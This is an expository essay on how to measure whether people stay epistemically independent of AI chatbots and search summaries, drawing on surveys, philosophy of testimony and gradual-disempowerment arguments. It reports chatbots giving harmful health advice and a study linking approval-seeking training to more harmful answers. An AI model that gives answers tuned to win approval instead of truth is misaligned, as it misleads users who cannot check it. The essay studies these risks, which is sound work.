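# Measuring whether people stay epistemically independent of AI intermediaries

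## What an indicator of epistemic independence must tell apart

An AI intermediary is an AI system, such as a chatbot or the AI summary at the top of a search page, that stands between a person and sources of information. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots. Much of this use is as harmless as relying on an encyclopedia, but some of it may leave people unable to notice or correct the system's errors. Researchers have begun to look for ways to measure the difference. The ability at stake, epistemic independence, is a person's retained ability to reach, check and, where needed, replace what an AI intermediary tells them.

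Two patients with the same illness might ask a chatbot what they should eat, get the same sensible answer, and follow it without checking. One is a retired nurse who knows which charity publishes dietary guidance for the illness, can read it, and would question a strange answer. The other would not know where to look, would struggle with the guidance if he found it, and would not recognize a strange answer. The company's logs for that day would be the same for both patients, with identical questions and answers and no clicks on a source.

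The two patients act differently when the answer is bad. In a Guardian test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries placed above search results, one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, Search Engine Journal reported. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and said that following it could be really dangerous. Google disputed the reporting, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of its summaries are factual. The nurse would probably have questioned that dietary advice, while the other patient would have cut the fat from his meals.

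Schooling is a poor stand-in for this ability. In October 2026 Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, retold the case of a 60-year-old who had studied nutrition at college. After reading in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, the man ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, and his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. One case proves little about anyone else, but a survey would not have marked him as vulnerable. Illingworth then put the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, but he criticised what they left out. Omissions are harder to notice than absurd claims, so better chatbots do not solve the problem.

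Usage figures are an even worse indicator of epistemic independence than schooling. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, including 44% of college graduates and 23% of people with a high-school education or less. If use meant dependence, college graduates would be far more dependent than people who stopped at high school. Some use is also a kind of checking, since 22% of adults use a chatbot to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor.

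Whether people follow up on an AI's answer is a limited indicator of their independence. In the poll behind KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of those who had asked an AI about their physical health did not follow up with a health professional. Some of them will have asked something trivial, and some may have read a hospital's website instead. Others had nobody to follow up with. Of those who used AI for health, 18% said that having no regular doctor, or being unable to get an appointment, was a major reason for turning to it. Someone in that position may be willing to check the chatbot's answers but have no alternative to it.

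### Reliance, dependence and independence

Reliance is the observable use of an AI's output in forming a belief or doing a task. The two patients rely on the chatbot equally. Overreliance is the narrower case of accepting wrong AI output when one could have known better. Neither patient overrelies on the day the chatbot gives the sensible answer, because that answer is not wrong.

According to the literature reviewed in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), people's reliance on AI ranges from using it as a convenient tool to near-total deference, and the same person's attitude varies with the task, the domain and their own expertise. So it makes little sense to call someone epistemically independent in general. A nurse who can judge a chatbot's medical advice may be unable to judge its account of tax law. An indicator has to be specific to a domain, and preferably to a kind of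 question.

Epistemic dependence means believing something on another's word without having the evidence for it oneself. Most people believe their date of birth because they got it from their parents and a birth certificate, and most people who believe that vaccines work have never read a trial. Philosophers call learning by being told "testimony" and have long argued over when it is justified. Hardly any recommend doing without it, since a person who accepted only what they had personally established would know almost nothing. A person can therefore be epistemically independent and still take a great many beliefs on the word of others. A nurse who takes a chatbot's word, for example, is still independent if they keep the means to stop taking it.

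Some lost skills do not matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not count it as a loss of power when people who have satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. They also do not count deference in itself as a loss of power, since children properly defer to parents. They see harm when the result is inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not really the person's own, or actions at odds with the person's values.

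Using that definition, they ran an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. The rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up than the baseline, so user satisfaction does not guard against such harm.

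This is the best evidence so far about harm in ordinary use, but it cannot separate the two patients. Sharma and colleagues state that their definition covers outcomes, not capacities. They also had to work from single transcripts, which end when the user closes the window. Both patients got good advice, so both correctly count as unharmed under this definition. They differ in what would have happened if they had received a different answer.

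Newspapers, librarians and search engines also stand between people and sources. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, argues that chatbots are different because a search engine returned a ranked list with its sources in view, which nudged users to compare them, whereas a chatbot combines searching, filtering and explaining in one fluent reply. This is a difference of degree, since search engines also chose what people saw and many people never looked past the top result. Still, the comparison of sources, which used to happen partly in front of the user, now happens mostly out of view.

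Making an AI more deserving of trust does not ensure that its users are epistemically independent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) sets out three properties for such an AI: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behavior. All three are properties of the system, while epistemic independence is a property of the person using it.

### Four candidate measures

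The definition of epistemic independence has three verbs in it, reach, check and replace, and four kinds of measurement bear on them.

- **Access to primary sources:** can people get from an AI's claim to the document, data or witness it came from, and make sense of what they find there?
- **Verification:** how often do people test an AI's claim against something other than that same answer, and do they catch the errors?
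- **Diversity of channels:** do people regularly get information by other routes, so that a replacement is already at hand?
- **Performance without AI:** how well do people do the same task when the system is unavailable?

Each of these indicators can mislead when used alone. The nurse scores zero on verification on the day of the question, though she is the independent one of the pair. Someone with five news apps has little diversity of sources if all five draw on the same AI summary. And someone may open every link an AI provides without understanding any of the pages.

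Formulas built on performance scores can miss the point as well. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, want to separate AI use that strengthens people from use that replaces their thinking. They write $Q_H$ for a person's score alone, $Q_A$ for the AI's score alone, and $Q_{HA}$ for the score of the two together. Their dependency ratio is

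$$D = \frac{Q_A}{Q_{HA}}$$

and they read values from 0.8 to 1 as domination by the AI. Suppose the chatbot gets 90 of 100 diet questions right and both patients accept every answer. Then $Q_{HA}$ is 0.9 for each of them, and $D$ is exactly 1 for each of them. Alone, the nurse would get perhaps 70 questions right and the other patient 20, and neither number appears anywhere in $D$.

Their drift rate comes closer, because it uses periodic tests with the AI switched off:

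$$HCDR = \frac{Q_H(t_2) - Q_H(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

A negative value means that unaided performance is getting worse. But if neither patient changes between the two tests, the drift is zero for both, which satisfies Di Santi and Florida's condition for sustainable use ($HCDR \geq 0$), even though one patient scored 20 both times. A rate of change can identify people who are losing an ability, but identifying people who never had it requires the level itself. However, Di Santi and Florida ask for their metrics to be read together, describe their cut-offs for $D$ as heuristic, and have tried the framework only in a simulation.

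### Who wants such indicators, and why

Much of the demand comes from people worried about something far larger than diet advice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently, without any AI system seizing power. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and the Claude study. They and their coauthors reason that societies serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures have always needed human labor and human minds to function. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears. In their view, the deliberate steering then weakens too, because losses in one system spread to the others. For example, economic power buys political influence,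 and culture shapes what voters want.

In their discussion of culture, Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of the scenario, in which people experience culture increasingly through AI systems that "curate, interpret, and personalize content". They say this is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to steer culture's direction or keep harmful ideas in check.

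They therefore call for metrics of human influence. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that humans rather than AI systems created, the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI, and changes in how culture passes from one person to another. They also want tests of how well AI systems can sway people's emotions, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies, and better monitoring of how deployed systems influence their users.

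The single short paragraph that lists these metrics does not specify a population, unit, sampling method or baseline for any of them. None of the metrics measures what a person could do if the AI were wrong or absent, so the two patients would look alike on all of them. Kulveit and colleagues know that the list is a start. Their open research questions include how to tell beneficial augmentation from harmful displacement, and where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

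*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, also argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering from disempowering uses. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, that alone does not show that anyone has lost power. The post suggests testing for "rubber-stamping" by sending human overseers examples that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. A commenter replied that such tests will mostly catch the failures that testers already expect, and will miss overseers who notice a problem but have reasons to keep quiet. That seems right, but it is only an objection to relying on the test alone.

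Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the research organization RAND, observe in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose to track which groups have enough power to settle a decision, how small those groups can be, and how many humans are in them. One route to erosion in their model is agenda control, where AI systems shape which options reach the human decision-makers. If nine committee members all read the same AI briefing, counting the humans would give the committee a perfect score, even if none of them could have found an option that the briefing left out. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which requires keeping the expertise to do it. Epistemic independence is very nearly this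 same ability applied to information.

The scenario behind much of this is contested. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios are implausible as they stand because nearly all the feedback in them runs one way. Each loss of influence leads to further losses, and society does not respond. In past technological upheavals, people resisted. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers fought for rules on AI in 2023. Because people interpret what is happening to them, organize and push back, and countries regulate differently, he expects futures to diverge, with backlash and open conflict in some of them. He concedes that some paths may still end in the disempowerment the scenarios describe.

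This is a strong objection to treating the scenario as a forecast. The survey by Kikuchi and colleagues even offers a hint of the brake he has in mind, since 21% of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, against 60% of those who are more excited. It is less clear how far the objection applies to information. The textile workers could see the looms, but a patient whose chatbot omits a side effect sees what looks like a complete answer, and people do not organize against an omission they have not noticed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, which it calls "calibration debt": each satisfactory use raises people's reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to bring it back down to the level the system's reliability warrants. This is a proposed mechanism, and nobody has yet measured the debt across a population.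 But if it is roughly right, the corrective feedback Jedlička is counting on would be weakest here, and indicators are one way to supply it.

A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* accepted the danger but thought that power would more likely concentrate in a few humans, or in misaligned AI systems, than be lost by humanity as a whole. If so, the ability to check and replace an AI intermediary matters at least as much as it does in the paper's scenario, because someone in particular might be deciding what the intermediary leaves out.

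People who reject this whole line of thought can still want the measurements, as teachers, hospitals and media regulators do. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) reports a classroom experiment on climate change, motivated by the concern that a tool that gives finished answers can weaken students' sense of responsibility for judging what counts as knowledge, while one that questions them can strengthen it. Hours of use cannot distinguish these effects, because students could spend the same amount of time with either tool. A hospital that uses AI to look up drug interactions has an interest in knowing what its staff can do during an outage. A media regulator who wants the public to reach more than one publisher needs figures on access and diversity, for the same reasons that earlier regulators worried about newspaper monopolies.

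The tools for measuring epistemic independence are still incomplete. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, the field has yet to establish what "appropriate reliance" means, and its studies rarely measure whether people lose skills or agency as they use AI. Many of its measures also come from experiments in which a person accepted or rejected a single recommendation, which is very different from having an open-ended conversation about what to eat.

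## When depending on an AI for information is justified

Researchers disagree about what "appropriate reliance" means partly because it depends on when it is reasonable to believe something on someone else's word. Philosophers argued about that question for decades before chatbots existed. Their arguments show why depending on an AI can be sensible, and under what conditions.

### Why dependence is normal

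*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with beliefs that Hardwig held without evidence, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe a claim they haven't investigated if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has investigated it and has good evidence for it. In his view, this is true even if the person could never do the investigation, judge how well the other person did it, or understand the explanation. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

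B's reasons show that A is worth listening to, but they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. So a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. For example, a patient can trust a family doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who trusts a published trial, and the chain ends with the researchers who ran the trial.

Hardwig called the advice to think for oneself a "romantic ideal". Anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Checking up on an expert does not restore self-reliance, since a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is then relying on several doctors. Elizabeth Fricker reached a similar conclusion in *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006). A person who met the supposed ideal she examined, one who "takes no one else's word for anything" (quoted in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*),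 would know very little.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows them.

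He did allow that laypeople can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These grounds matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

Hardwig's argument therefore justifies relying on a chatbot only if the user has good reasons to think that the answer rests on someone's evidence. A chatbot's diet advice may be based on a dietitian's guideline, a forum post, or nothing at all, and may sound equally confident in each case.

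### What a layperson can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, examined how a non-expert could get such reasons. He considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject himself. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, but people can look for each kind of evidence when judging a chatbot.

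A novice usually cannot check an expert's premises but can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while another leaves some unanswered. Goldman thought this was some evidence of expertise. He warned against putting much weight on speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A chatbot can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection in seconds, whether or not the reply is correct, so its performance in an argument is poor evidence of expertise for a layperson. A user who knows part of the subject can still check that part.

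**Agreement.** People often put the same question to another chatbot. Goldman's analysis shows when this helps. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X(H)$ and $Y(H)$ mean that sources $X$ and $Y$ believe it. The weight of their agreement is

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),\, H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),\, \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the weight of $X$'s opinion alone. The right-hand fraction measures how much more likely $Y$ is to agree with $X$ when $X$ is right than when $X$ is wrong. If $Y$ simply copies $X$, that fraction is 1 and the agreement adds no weight.

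Suppose a patient thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a chatbot endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its endorsement should raise his confidence to 90%. The endorsement of an equally accurate, independent source would raise it further, to almost 99%. A second chatbot that always repeated the first one's answer would leave his confidence at 90%. If the second chatbot instead endorsed 95% of the true claims the first endorsed and 60% of the false ones, its agreement should raise his confidence only to about 93%. Companies train their chatbots on much of the same text, and the chatbots often search the same web, so they are likely to share some errors. A pharmacist's agreement should raise his confidence more, unless the pharmacist got the answer from the chatbot.

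A medical licence is evidence that other doctors have examined its holder. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are test scores and outside evaluations, which can be more detailed than anything a patient could learn about a doctor. But a score applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the questions it was given, and the company may replace that version within months. A layperson also needs an expert's help to judge whether the test questions resembled their own.

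**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An expert's interests are often relatively easy for a novice to find out. Chatbot users know that a company is selling them a product, but they can rarely tell how this affects a particular answer. In the Claude study, users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations with greater potential for harm, so a company that trained its chatbot to win approval could make it worse without intending to. Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for novices to detect, because the other experts they consult share it. The same would be true if every company trained its chatbots this way.

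Goldman thought **track records** might be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Some answers that only experts can check at first become easy for a novice to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who could not have diagnosed the fault can tell that the car now runs.

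Track records are in one respect better evidence about chatbots than about doctors, because a tester can ask a chatbot a thousand questions with known answers and count the errors. An individual user's experience covers some answers much better than others. Users can see whether code runs or directions lead to the station, but a cancer patient may never find out whether a diet harmed him, and users may never notice that an answer left something out. Someone who has learned to trust a chatbot on recipes and train times has learned little about its medical advice. So the most useful evidence exists mainly where an institution has collected it and shown it to users.

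### Whether a chatbot can give testimony

Even a complete record of a chatbot's accuracy would not show who is responsible for its mistakes. Philosophers who debate whether a chatbot's output is testimony are largely disagreeing about that responsibility.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that a chatbot's output is not testimony. Theories of testimony usually assume that the speaker intends to tell the hearer something, that others can hold the speaker responsible for its truth, and that the hearer can trust the speaker as one person trusts another. Freiman argues that machines meet none of these conditions. But a chatbot also differs from an instrument such as a fuel gauge, because it produces sentences whose content people can assess and criticize. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that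 come from a non-human source in ordinary language.

Freiman's main opponent is the philosopher Green, who argued in 2006 and 2008 that beliefs from machines can be testimony-based because they can have the same content and standing as beliefs from people, the hearer uses the same abilities to form them, and the experience is the same. Freiman sees a serious drawback in this view, which is that it would blur the line between human and non-human agents. Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), takes a position between the two, treating AIs as if they were testifiers to model how people should respond to them.

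The speaker at a 2023 meeting of the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* called chatbot output "fake testimony" because it imitates an act of communication that never took place. The speaker also asked whether this difference in kind from real testimony changes how information can spread. Many people treat chatbots as speakers anyway. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that they argue with chatbots, get frustrated by evasive answers and cite the output in discussions. Companies encourage this by building systems that apologize and correct themselves. Part of the paper's evidence is an invitation to readers to examine their own habits, which does not show how common the attitude is.

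Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A patient who gets bad advice from a doctor can ask for reasons, report the doctor or sue. Google's reply to the Guardian, that the vast majority of its summaries are factual, addresses reliability but not who accepts responsibility for the particular sentence a patient read.

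If Sparrow et al. are right, patients are better justified in relying on a chatbot when their hospital adopts it and accepts responsibility for its answers, even if the answers stay the same. Green holds that responsibility makes no such difference if the answers are equally reliable. So a test of accuracy alone can settle whether people's dependence is justified only if Green is right. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow et al. would also want to record whether users can reach a person who will take responsibility for what the chatbot told them.

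A related dispute is whether reliability alone is enough to justify a belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Internalists hold that the believer must also have access to good reasons. *Architecting Trust* sides with the reliabilists, arguing that an AI need not understand the truth as long as it reliably tracks it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, replies that these models pass on information that other people have already justified. Hila argues that people who settle for this get correct answers but gradually stop understanding them, and that society then produces less of the understanding that the models draw on. The paper does not measure this decline.

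### Degrees of autonomy and signs of failure

Epistemic autonomy, the philosophers' term for thinking for oneself, is easier to reconcile with dependence if it comes in degrees. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, list four typical features of it: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. Because well-founded trust is one of the four, Hardwig's layperson can have considerable autonomy while depending on experts for nearly everything.

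Bracker and van Woudenberg give the example of Agnes, who uses the writing assistant Grammarly. Her autonomy in using it is minimal when she is nine years old but high when she is a professional editor, because by then she is competent to judge its suggestions. The same system can therefore enhance one user's autonomy and diminish another's. Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent while keeping an illusion of competence. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they could manage without their chatbot, since people who deceive themselves in this way will say yes.

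Even skilled users can misjudge an AI's output while working with it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) attributes this to a lack of reliable signs of failure. With most tools, people can work without close attention until they notice a sign that something is wrong. A broken shovel looks and feels broken, radiologists learn to spot the conditions that spoil an MRI scan, such as a patient not holding their breath, and pilots learn what to do when a warning light comes on. But an AI system's wrong answers often look just like its right ones, and confidence scores are unreliable because a system can be highly confident and wildly wrong.

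Without warning signs, users have only a general idea of the system's reliability, so they may doubt good answers or accept bad ones. Their skills can also fade. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people who hand over part of the work lose knowledge and confidence in their own judgment, which makes them less likely to reject a bad suggestion. Other tools also erode skills, as calculators did with mental arithmetic. But users who have neither warning signs nor expertise could lose much of their ability to tell good decisions from bad ones.

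Buijsman and colleagues' evidence for a decline in knowledge and skills is suggestive. Financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers' data and how to do tasks unaided as their reliance on AI grew. Auditors who had mainly worked with audit software were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. The finance result is self-reported, and much of the other evidence they cite concerns older software, which does not converse. They do not treat the decline as inevitable, and they recommend informing users about the risk of failure, dividing work carefully between person and machine, and designing training that protects skills.

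### The extended-mind objection

Losing a skill to a dependable tool may not be a loss. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) compared two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address lies partly in the notebook. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga without part of her brain. If a chatbot is part of how someone thinks, the two might know things together, and testing the person alone would be a mistake.

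Buijsman and colleagues accept some of this. They say that a programmer who loses some ability to write code unaided may have lost nothing that matters if the programmer and the AI together write better code than before. People who depend on technology often lose control over one task but gain control over their larger goals.

But a chatbot gives its user claims that he has never considered, and the company can alter it overnight. Otto, by contrast, wrote the address down because he had already accepted it, and his notebook changes only when he changes it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that Otto's earlier acceptance helps make the notebook part of his mind, though they were unsure whether it was necessary. If it is, the objection does not apply to a chatbot's new answers. Critics of the theory also reply that a tool can support thinking without being part of it, as a crutch supports walking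 without being part of the leg.

Even if a person and a chatbot count as one system, as the theory holds, we still have to ask how well that system catches its own mistakes. Authorities sensibly test a short-sighted driver's eyesight with her glasses on, and she knows at once if they break. But when a chatbot leaves out a drug's side effect, often only the user could notice. If he has lost the knowledge to do so, the pair can no longer catch the omission. Hardwig's idea that a community can know what no member knows does not solve this problem, because someone in the community still has to hold the evidence.

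The objection is therefore most convincing where the tool is nearly always available, its failures are obvious, and people do not need the lost skill for anything else. Mental arithmetic comes close to meeting these conditions, since calculators are everywhere and rarely wrong, but asking a chatbot medical questions fits them much less well.

### Four testable conditions

These arguments suggest four conditions under which depending on an AI for information is justified. Each condition is specific to a person and a kind of question, can be tested, and has philosophical opponents.

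1. **The person's trust responds to the system's track record.** People should trust the system more on questions where it has done well and less where it has done badly, and adjust when the record changes. Researchers can test this by comparing people's reliance with the system's measured accuracy on each kind of question. Reductionists about testimony would agree. As *The value of testimonial-based beliefs in the face of AI-generated quasi-testimony* (2024) sets out their view, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable and no evidence that the statement is false or improbable. Anti-reductionists would reject the condition because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that testimony is a source of warrant in itself. They can say this about a chatbot only if its output is testimony, which Freiman denies. Hila would want more than a good record,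 namely that people understand the grounds for claims in their own fields.

2. **The person would notice contrary evidence.** This concerns what would happen if the answer were wrong, and it separates the two patients from the diet example even on a day when both get good advice. Seeded-error tests, which plant known mistakes in AI answers, measure it directly. How much effort people should spend on looking for errors depends on what checking costs and what a mistake would cost. A simple reliabilist would reject the condition, since a belief that comes from a highly reliable system is justified whether or not the believer is alert, though more careful versions make an exception for people who ignore evidence they have. Hardwig would object to asking laypeople to weigh the evidence themselves, because he thought that only experts could judge whether a layperson's objection was a good one.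 Noticing a problem and taking it to someone competent is enough to meet the condition.

3. **An alternative route exists.** The person needs some other source that does not depend on the same system, and has to be able to reach and understand it. Tests of access to sources and counts of the channels people use bear on this. Hardwig's account has no such requirement. In a village with one good doctor and no other source of medical knowledge, the villagers have good reasons to believe her, and the lack of a second doctor does not weaken them. This is a fair point about what they should believe today. But if the doctor starts making mistakes, a villager who notices has nowhere to go. Some of the people in KFF's poll who turned to AI because they had no regular doctor may be in the same position. Asking the chatbot may be the most reasonable thing they can do, and the remedy is a doctor, not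 a warning about overreliance.

4. **The person could reverse the reliance at bearable cost.** An alternative may exist and still be out of practical reach, for example if someone has not read a medicine leaflet in years and would need months to relearn how. What counts as bearable depends on how soon the person would need the answer and what is at stake. Withdrawal tests, which take the AI away and compare people's performance with that of people who never had it, give an idea of the cost. Defenders of the extended mind would reject this condition, since nobody expects a short-sighted driver to show that she could go back to driving without glasses. They would ask instead that the tool seldom fail and that a replacement be available quickly. For a chatbot, a replacement that works the same way would restore the service after an outage, but it might well repeat the original's mistakes.

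## Defining reliance so that it can be measured

To test those four conditions, researchers first have to establish how much a person relies on the AI. Asking a chatbot five health questions a week could mean heavy reliance or hardly any. The person asking might be the father of a newborn or a pharmacist checking his memory, and without the chatbot he might have searched the web, phoned a nurse, or dropped the question. To interpret the number, we need to know whose reliance it describes, on which kind of question, over what period, and compared with what.

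### Choices that come before the data

Average reliance doesn't show how reliance is spread across people. If half of a town takes every health question to a chatbot and the other half takes none, the average is 50%, the same as in a town where every resident splits their questions evenly between the chatbot and a doctor. But in the first town, an outage would leave half the residents without their usual source. The spread matters differently in a profession, because a hospital may need only one person on each shift who can check a drug interaction unaided. Researchers know most about novices, who were tested in 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

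The measured rate of reliance also depends on whether a study counts conversations or students. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 315 conversations that university students had with ChatGPT during course quizzes in autumn 2023. The students followed the AI's advice in about 52% of the conversations. That figure excludes 34 of the 216 students assigned to use the AI, because they never used it, and students who came back for another question are counted more than once.

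A chatbot can be wrong about the maximum dose of a painkiller, but there may be no correct answer to whether someone should change careers. For questions like the second, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) suggests looking at outcomes, such as whether users achieved what they wanted, though these may take weeks to appear. The paper also separates overreliance, which can happen with a single answer, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the AI for one's own judgment. One day's log may show someone accepting a false answer, but detecting overdependence takes months of records.

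Long records can mislead too. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, collected 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022. They looked for requests in which people asked the AI to interpret, judge, decide or write something for them instead of asking for help in doing it themselves. The share of such requests rose steadily among personal questions. Among all messages it rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, but this trend was weaker and could be due to chance. The first three months also contained only 82 messages, from three people.

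The hardest choice is what to compare AI use with. The baseline can be people's own past behavior, similar people who do not use AI, or a particular alternative such as a web search. People who work without AI are becoming hard to find. In August 2025, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so METR came to consider the results unreliable. The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Studies of information seeking face a similar problem, since a web search now often begins with an AI summary.

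### Asking people

Surveys are cheap, cover use on every device, and can measure feelings that logs don't record. But how people feel about an AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. For example, someone without a doctor may distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice.

People also misremember what they do. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rank their uses of AI before seeing an analysis of their messages. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use, and random guessing among the eight options would have produced six or seven. Asking the AI to make a decision was the most common use but came fourth in the self-reports. Participants ranked getting information to make their own judgment second, but it was second to last in the data. The sample was small and consisted of regular users, and a language model classified the messages, though 51 of the 52 accepted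 its analysis as accurate. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) warns that errors in self-reported counts are most likely among the heaviest users, the people a survey of reliance most needs to describe correctly.

People may also misjudge what the help does for them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested this in a preregistered study of 1,237 US adults. They wrote 24 short tasks, including looking up facts, summarizing an article and explaining how to boil an egg. One sample of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take them alone and with help. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, while a hidden timer recorded their times. The researchers discarded wrong and careless answers so that rushed work would not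 shorten the measured times.

On average, people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task, compared with 17 seconds for help from a highly intelligent person. When a different sample did the tasks, AI made no significant difference to the average time, and people who used it took 58 seconds longer than predicted. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks but no time on the easy ones. Yet people who used AI rated the work as less effortful, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time, but their experiment did not test this directly.

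The study is limited because GPT-4o is an old model, every task took less than five minutes, and the predictions came mostly from different people than the timings. Still, people's predictions of how long they would take alone were off by less than three seconds on average, which is encouraging for surveys. People may be able to say how they would manage without AI on simple, familiar tasks, but it is unclear whether they could do so for a medical question they have never researched.

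Researchers also can't correct people's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount, because self-reports can err in either direction. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares two trials with programmers. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. In a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, developers finished 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%. Today's tools are much stronger, so these figures are little guide to how useful they are. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold speedup. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the gap in the 2025 trial.

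Researchers can reasonably use a survey to ask whether someone has a doctor, which services they used yesterday, or how they feel about using them. They should not treat the answer "AI saves me a lot of time" as a measurement of time saved.

### Counting use

Logs do not depend on people's memory, but they cover only some of what people do. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing records from home computers and probably underestimates use, since it misses apps and use at work. Someone who appears to have stopped using a chatbot may have moved to its phone app.

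Even a complete log can measure something other than reliance. Google's chief executive has said that the share of the company's new code generated by AI rose from 25% to 50% and then to 75% between 2024 and 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that Google did not disclose how it measured this, and that a share of code does not measure productivity. It does not measure reliance either, because an engineer who specifies every function and reads every line may add as much AI code to the total as a colleague who does neither.

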